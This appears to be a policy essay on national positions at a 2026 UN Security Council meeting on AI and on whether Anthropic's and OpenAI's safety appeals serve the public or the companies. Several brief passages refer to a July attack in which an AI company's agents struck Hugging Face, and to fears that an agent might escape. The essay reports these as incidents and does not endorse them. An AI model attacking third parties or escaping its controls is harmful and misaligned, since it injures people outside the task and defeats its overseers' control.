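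In a Semafor opinion piece, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that AI development accelerate without ground rules from governments, and contrasted Trump even with Xi. That was a fair description of the week in New York on safety, but the United States had more support on growth. Landau said that more than twenty countries supported an American declaration on AI and opportunity, though a country can endorse innovation and still want safety rules.

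### China

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, took a position much closer to the executives' than Kratsios did. Xinhua reports that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI's risks, and for a crackdown on misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs. He said people should always keep the final decision over military AI. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, developing countries to have a larger voice, and governments to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. The report mentions no limits on training or inspection of companies, the measures that would restrain China's own developers most.

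Much of Fu's speech was about access to technology. He said that every country had a right to choose AI products according to its needs and the market, and that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He attacked exclusive groups that force others to take sides, and powers that seek "digital hegemony", as ABC News quotes him. He named no country, but the description fits American export controls and the coalitions that Altman and Amodei had proposed that summer. He also argued that such groups would split technical standards and leave the world with incompatible systems, which he considered a security hazard. This argument for common standards is close to Altman's.

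Fu had been working on this theme for months. In May he told a group of UN members cooperating to build AI capacity that global governance of AI had to keep pace with the times (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). Many governments in that group are more immediately concerned with getting access to AI than with losing control of it.

China supports both UN governance and open models, and whether the two are compatible depends on timing. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so a framework that took five years to negotiate could not control the models that Chinese companies published in the meantime. Beijing could largely solve this problem itself by requiring its companies to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them.

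The right to free choice is harder to reconcile with binding rules. A country free to choose any AI might choose one that its neighbours consider unsafe. Fu could answer that states are free to limit their own choices by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons. But a government that wanted to avoid a strict rule could quote his speech in its defence.

Commercial interest explains part of the Chinese position. Chinese products have won users abroad partly because they cost less than American ones, so open models and free choice are good for Chinese companies. Beijing would also give up little in a UN process that gives every country a voice and imposes few duties. The policy also benefits others, including Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to drive out an American company's agents. Only China's ambassador presented its case to the Council. France had also invited the Chinese developers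 DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements, Roytburg reports, but neither was among the four briefers.

### Russia

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant, first of all, making sure that people control what it does. According to 尚 and 谭, the deputy ambassador also said that each state should decide on those controls itself, and that any international dialogue had to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

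Consensus would give every participant a veto, whereas only five countries have one in the Security Council. An intergovernmental process would give companies and scientists an advisory role at most, which was a pointed request at a meeting where company heads gave three of the four briefings. National control would let the Russian army write its own rules for AI in weapons.

Russia and the United States both want states to make their own rules. Russia would still let governments negotiate as long as any of them could block the result, while the United States objects to global governance even if everyone else agrees to it.

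The Russian demand for human control is hard to reconcile with reports from the war in Ukraine. ABC News mentions a Russian drone that seemed to use AI to act autonomously in August. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the General Assembly there was already a real possibility that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and he wanted peace before then. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons already work by consensus among governments, as Russia prefers, and have produced no binding rules in thirteen years.

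### Britain, France and Liberia

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the companies' warning almost entirely. He told the Council that the companies were saying "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised that Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. 尚 and 谭 report that he also wanted governments to ensure that AI companies are transparent, and argued that people would get AI's great benefits only if it was regulated. On that last point he disagreed with Trump, who treats regulation and growth as opposites.

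Britain's record is mixed. It held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up a government institute to test frontier models. But in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That refusal is compatible with wanting stronger rules. However, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and its government had introduced no bill to create them by the end of 2025, which makes Britain's request to the G20 for global standards less convincing.

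France went furthest among the permanent members in calling for global rules. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write rules together under the UN and create a global mechanism to govern AI. His position is close to Amodei's idea of pacing, but Barrot applied it to every developer. In November 2023, however, France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, preferring codes of conduct. The accidents of 2026 may explain the change, since Barrot later described the Council meeting as a response to them. His call for rules would be more convincing if France said which binding duties it would now accept for its own AI companies.

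Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia joined the Council in January 2026 for a two-year term, with a vote but no veto. Countries in its position have the clearest interest in global rules, because they share the risks but control none of the companies. They also have the least to offer in a negotiation. Liberia has no frontier laboratory to slow down and can't credibly threaten to build one. Its best chance is to work with other elected members, because France or Britain would need their votes to pass a resolution.

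### Coalitions of like-minded states

Because not all countries agree, some have begun working with those that do. Just before the General Assembly opened, the leaders of more than twenty countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures and warned that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. Roytburg notes that neither the United States nor China supported the call. The main groupings of 2026 have quite different aims.

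| Initiative | Date | Supporters | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | June | More than 20 countries, led by the United States | Partnerships among free-market economies and few restrictions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July | 29 countries, led by China and none of them Western | An intergovernmental body open to all countries |
| Leaders' appeal | September | More than 20 countries, mostly European | Binding safety measures for advanced AI |
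| Paris Call | November | Led by France | A common framework for evaluating frontier models |

An agreement among a few countries can become global. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as membership grew, and eventually every country joined. AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies make most of the dangerous product. But the chemical makers were developing substitutes to sell instead, while an AI developer that gives up a more powerful model has nothing equivalent to offer its customers.

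The Montreal Protocol also had the United States, one of the largest producers, among its first signatories. Neither the United States nor China, where companies train most frontier models, has joined the European appeal. Its supporters have a large market, however, and could require safety tests for access to it. The American and Chinese groupings each include a country with leading developers but promise little that would restrain them.

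The Center on International Cooperation saw three kinds of cooperation developing at once during the week in New York: these coalitions, the narrow agreement between the United States and China, and the UN's new universal processes, where the other efforts "might eventually meet". They seem most likely to meet through common tests. A European safety law and an alert between Washington and Beijing both require an agreed way to describe what a model can do, and governments can use the same test without agreeing on who should govern AI.

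### From September to December 2026

The Council returned to technology on 24 November with an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Fu largely repeated his earlier position. He said AI could support peace or drive escalation, again asked for the UN to be the main channel, and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). That warning is again aimed at technology barriers, but it also shows a limit to what China would accept from the Council, because any binding resolution on frontier AI would have to treat the technology as a matter of security.

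The Council's membership is about to become less favourable to France. Slovenia, which initiated the four-country statement on AI in December 2025 according to the Stimson Center, left the Council that month, and the terms of Denmark and Greece end with 2026. France will then be the only one of the four with a seat and will need new partners among the elected members. Guterres, who warned about AI more insistently than any previous UN leader, also leaves office at the end of 2026.

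The US midterm elections of 3 November could not by themselves change the position Kratsios had given the Council, because the president conducts foreign policy and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. If a president signed an AI treaty, two thirds of the senators present would have to approve it. That majority is hard to get even for a popular cause. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier.

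The elections matter more for domestic law. Congress could require frontier developers to test their models and report incidents, as OpenAI had asked, and such a law would cover most of the world's leading companies without any foreign government's agreement. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. People in other countries who support global rules may gain more from an American safety law than from another UN meeting, though they would have no say in the law's contents.

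American policy towards other governments became more practical during the autumn. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the United States and China to exchange testing practices, but this is still coordination of the kind Helberg had described in June. Trump has not withdrawn his objection to global governance, and Bessent's plan would not require him to.

The next large test is the G20, which brings together the main rich and emerging economies, including the United States, China and Russia. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and scheduled the leaders' summit near Miami for mid-December. Its themes include lighter regulation and new technology, so Miliband's promise would reverse the agenda. The country holding the presidency has real influence over what the group discusses, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding.

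Britain has used the G20 to create standards before. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, it hosted the London summit at which leaders established the Financial Stability Board. The board coordinates standards for banks and other financial firms and reviews whether its members apply them, but it cannot force anyone to comply, and national regulators write the binding rules. A similar board for AI would fit Altman's request for common standards and leave lawmaking to each country, as Kratsios wants. But leaders agreed on the financial board after a crisis had already damaged all their economies, while Miliband would be asking them to act before AI had done comparable damage, and he would also need Trump's consent.

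## Whether the appeal serves the public or the companies

Some governments rejected common rules on grounds of sovereignty. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, suspected that the companies wanted rules because they would profit from them. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to its advantage. Sacks had made it since October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the alleged strategy is to frighten the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, so that startups and open models drop out.

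The accusation combines three questions: whether Altman and Amodei believe their warnings, whether their companies would gain if governments acted on them, and whether the proposals are good. The answers can differ. In 2009, for example, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the market leader, had supported the law, as had leading health charities. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it hard for a smaller brand to win customers. Someone could think that Philip Morris was cynical and profited, and still think the law was good for the public. A rule can also be harmful or useless even if its sponsor is honest or loses a lot of money because of it.

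Motives matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Hugging Face and METR published their own accounts of the July attack, so OpenAI is not the only source for it. Claims about unreleased models are usually harder to check because they depend on the company that has the models. Readers can judge the proposals without trusting the companies, since anyone can read them and work out whom they would restrain.

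### Whether they believe the warnings

Neither Altman nor Amodei had a frontier model to sell when he began to address AI risk. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei dates his own work on AI risk to 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic.

Many of their employees seem to share the fear. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so a slowdown could cost the signatories money. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It found that many employees no longer believed their companies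 could safely release their most capable internal models, according to *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026). These sources were anonymous and "many" is imprecise, but a company is unlikely to market a product by having its staff say it is too dangerous to sell.

So the belief in danger is probably sincere, but self-interest can shape belief in the remedy without anyone lying. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is for Anthropic to adopt careful practices that competitors then copy. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then usually take more interest in it. He also admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His strategy for making AI safe therefore gives him a reason to build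 one of the most valuable companies in the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that competitors copy the racing as well as the safety practices, which is not worth it if even the best practices are still far from adequate.

### What the companies could gain

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News four days after the Council meeting, made the fullest case that the companies were acting out of self-interest. It pointed to their coming share sales and the midterm elections of 3 November. Both companies needed fresh capital, and a reputation for caution could reassure investors in a nervous market. Both also wanted influence over any rules a new Congress might write.

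Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to please investors before the share sales and the elections. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In his account, a company that looks like the safest bet attracts investors, as well as deals for computing power with chipmakers and technology companies such as Nvidia and Google. Smaller competitors then struggle to get money or chips. Most of his argument would hold without any new law, although people often cite it as an argument about regulation. A safety rule would add to large companies' advantage if they could meet it more easily than small ones.

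PitchBook sells data on private companies and their deals, mostly to investors, so Rolfes is well placed to judge how money will move, which helps show whether the companies would gain. His job gives him no special knowledge of what Altman believes or whether an AI agent might escape. PitchBook's customers invest in both large and small AI companies, so its commercial interest does not clearly favour either side of the argument. Rolfes also infers a motive from a likely effect, which is weaker evidence than an internal memo or a witness.

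The companies could gain in other ways. Fear of AI-enabled hackers creates demand for AI-enabled defence, and Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling it. Investors can also take a warning that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. A company that has told investors about a danger is also harder to sue for hiding it.

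Amodei himself named one gain for the companies in his September essay, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Slowing down together lets companies keep the customers they would lose by slowing down alone, and sell their existing models for longer. This is a legitimate reason to coordinate, but cartels benefit their members in the same way.

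The warnings also caused problems for the companies. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the pledges to slow down had unsettled some of the companies' customers, and that their effect on the share sales was unclear. The warnings also annoyed the administration in Washington, which had already restricted Anthropic's models and could do so again. These reactions make it less likely that the appeal was a plan to please everyone with power over the companies.

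The timing also fits more than one explanation. The AP reported that the companies treated Jacob Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders. But neither company chose when he resigned, and France set the date of the Council meeting. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which is true; Amodei gave evidence to a US Senate committee in July 2023. This record makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its position for the share sale, but the company could have had a commercial interest in regulation throughout those years.

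### Who would bear the cost of each proposal

The argument about a moat depends on fixed costs. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column that its author says Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote, argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit but a startup cannot. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $65 billion in August, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Kahn. The same audit would take half the revenue of a startup that earned $10 million a year.

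A size threshold removes most of this problem. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported as a bill in 2025, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. At that size, the same audit would cost at most 1% of revenue. Kahn reports that Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, had answered Sacks similarly a year earlier, saying that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder.

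But a threshold protects a company only while the company stays below it. A challenger about to catch up with the leaders would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Thresholds also do little for developers of open-weight models. Some of these developers are large companies, and money does not solve the problem they all face, which is that users can remove the safeguards. The effects therefore differ by proposal. The table includes two proposals, a waiting period and chip controls, that Amodei made in his essays but did not put to the Council.

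| Proposal | Small or open-weight developer | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI for biological weapons | Little cost, unless developers must guarantee safeguards that users cannot remove | Little cost, as both already test for this |
| Common safety tests | A fixed cost, heavy without an exemption | Light if the tests resemble their own |
| Incident reports | Some monitoring and record-keeping | Heavy, because they run very large numbers of agents and have had serious incidents |
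| Strong evidence of safety before building | A barrier on reaching the frontier | Heavy if somebody else judges the evidence |
| Waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | None below the frontier | Heavy |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Heavy for Chinese developers, who publish the best open-weight models | A clear benefit |

Incident reporting is the proposal that is hardest to explain as a way to keep out competitors. A startup with a few agents will rarely have anything to report, whereas OpenAI would have had to tell others about the July attack while customers and investors were deciding whether to trust it. A waiting period would hold back the companies with the strongest internal models and let others catch up, which a leading company usually wants to prevent.

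Common tests are more open to capture, through their details more than their cost. If the standard copies what Anthropic and OpenAI already do, the two companies will comply from the start, while other developers will have to change their procedures. Testers can reduce this advantage by including smaller companies and open-weight developers when they write the standard. Those developers can hold Altman to his own request that standards not lock in incumbents.

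Licensing, which neither man requested at the Council, would carry the greatest risk. From 1938 to 1978 American airlines needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and the board admitted no new major airline in that time. An AI authority that judged safety cases could likewise keep out new developers if it came to see them as trouble. According to Kahn, Sacks also warned that an agency would create "long queues". These risks are reasons to give an authority deadlines and publish its decisions, but they do not show that a dangerous model should go ahead without a check.

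Chip controls, the most obviously self-serving item, were missing from Amodei's list at the Council. American companies would gain directly if Chinese rivals had fewer chips. There is also a safety argument for the controls, since they protect the lead that Amodei wants to use for careful work, but China's suspicion of them is reasonable.

Kahn gives a broader reply to the charge of capture by comparing AI rules to food safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite such rules, and the public is better off with them, even though large chains probably find them easier to follow than small restaurants do. The comparison is less reassuring for AI because only a handful of companies can build frontier models, whereas restaurants cost little to open and a city that loses a few still has thousands. On the other hand, there are few frontier companies mainly because computing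 power is so expensive, and an audit costs little by comparison.

### Sacks's challenge

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were welcome to slow down but should expect no government favours in return. He wrote that they were the frontier and that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks accused the companies of wanting an antitrust waiver to form a cartel, and an approval process that would replace product liability. The next day he told Bloomberg that making a product safe was a basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026).

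Sacks has a strong point, and Altman's own remarks support it. According to ABC News, Altman told the Council that OpenAI did not believe it was "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down. If that is right, OpenAI does not need the Security Council's help to delay a model. No law stops Anthropic or OpenAI from holding back, and together they could delay a large part of frontier AI development, though not Google's or China's.

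The reply is that one company's restraint does little if its competitors don't hold back too. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead and waits six weeks, it loses almost half its lead, and the public still faces whatever its competitors build. A company might accept that loss once, but not every few months if it wants to stay near the front. This explains why both companies want a rule for everybody, but it doesn't excuse a company that goes ahead with a model it believes is unsafe, because reckless rivals don't make that model any safer.

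Sacks's wording also leaves out the antitrust problem, since companies that "agree" to stop may need the waiver he refuses. According to the AP report, OpenAI's representatives had already told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. A government could address part of his objection by approving a narrow agreement on safety, publishing it, and forbidding any discussion of prices or customers.

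He proposes instead that companies be liable for the harm their products do. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission and not a natural ally of his, had said something similar. Liability has an advantage over audits because a company that causes no harm pays nothing. The European Union is also moving toward liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not carelessness.

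However, liability is a weak defence against the largest dangers. A company cannot lose more than everything it owns, so once damages exceed that, it loses nothing more if the disaster is worse. A small developer reaches that limit sooner, and someone who alters an open-weight model and cannot be found cannot be made to pay at all. The European rules also compensate only individuals, so they would not have helped Hugging Face, which is a company. In November, Amodei argued for both regulation and liability. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Such protection was one of the two things Sacks accused him of wanting.

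The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Sacks told Bloomberg that some transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors had no ties to any AI company. He doubts that METR qualifies. That doubt is fair even if METR's investigation of the July attack was good, because the investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Karpf, who distrusts the industry far more than Sacks does, adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that supervisors inside banks matter only because the government can punish the bank. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such power behind them.

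Sacks has his own interests. He invests in technology startups, the companies that heavy regulation would hurt most, and he advises a president who treats AI as a source of economic growth. These interests don't change the fact that Anthropic could slow down at any time.

### What the companies did from June to December 2026

In June, both companies published papers urging a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares, all within a fortnight, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). Both released models again in September, in the week or so before the Council met. These releases broke no promise, but delaying them by a fortnight would have been an easy way to show restraint.

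In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added monitoring and stricter test environments. The company said it also made the changes because an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's own framework. When the Associated Press asked about motives in September, OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the pause and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pause is evidence of restraint, though it followed an accident that would have forced most companies to stop and investigate.

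On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Without seeing the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether the company enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or punished contact with the kind of outside evaluator that Altman had promised to admit four weeks earlier. The three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That would matter in either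 case, because outside evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk.

The same day, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) gives a third-hand account in which the executives thought no regulation could pass yet but wanted to shape the rules politicians would adopt after a catastrophe. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If the account is accurate, it supports both sides. The executives probably believe the danger is real, since they are planning for it in private, but they are also preparing legislation in advance and expect to influence it.

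Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was worried enough to write an essay but not to delay the share sale. Ordinary shareholders will have very little control. According to Fortune, a trust whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board, and a company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. These arrangements make it harder for investors to force the company to hurry, and they weaken the idea that the founders are simply after money. They also give seven people a great deal of power, and the company will still need to earn enough to pay for its computing.

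The clearest test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race with such small leads.

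Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about one-twentieth of the six weeks, while the company's other research continues. They think the model slightly underestimates the effect. They favour a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so they were likely to find six weeks too short, but they expect more from a measure Anthropic is trying out, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more of the research, they expect full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. They estimate that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months.

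Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks may use up much of Anthropic's lead, which suggests that Amodei is sincere. But two or three days is little extra time for the public, so voluntary delays of this kind seem a poor substitute for a rule. Anthropic will also have benefited from the announcement, which came while it was presenting itself to investors as the careful company. The next day, *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) printed a Nasdaq ticker beside Anthropic's name.

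Amodei's defence is that "we have given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points to stay true to Anthropic's mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks this is true of some occasions but not others.

### Lobbying on actual bills

A speech to the Security Council commits a company to very little, so its positions on bills that impose particular duties are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic's record on such bills is fairly consistent. It supported SB 53 in California and opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies that want to capture a regulator usually prefer one set of rules and one office to lobby, so this position is evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to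 do so. However, the federal bills he asked Congress to pass at once were three measures on chips, which would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

OpenAI's position has changed more than Anthropic's. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed, while Anthropic said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. By September 2026 it was supporting California bills, but only until Congress passed the national law OpenAI wanted, which would override state rules on frontier risks. Even so, a company that helps pass a state law has to obey it until Congress overrides it, which may take years.

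People at both companies also put money into the midterm elections. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had personally helped to fund Leading the Future, a rival group that campaigns against strict state rules and launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. OpenAI is not responsible for how Brockman spends his own money, but a senator who heard the company ask for regulation could reasonably wonder which message to believe.

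Amodei's November essay contains the demand that would hurt Anthropic most. He wrote that the US government should be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. OpenAI's June blueprint had ruled out a power to block releases. Even this demand would partly benefit Anthropic, because Amodei also wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, and the government had held back Anthropic's models that summer without such a process.
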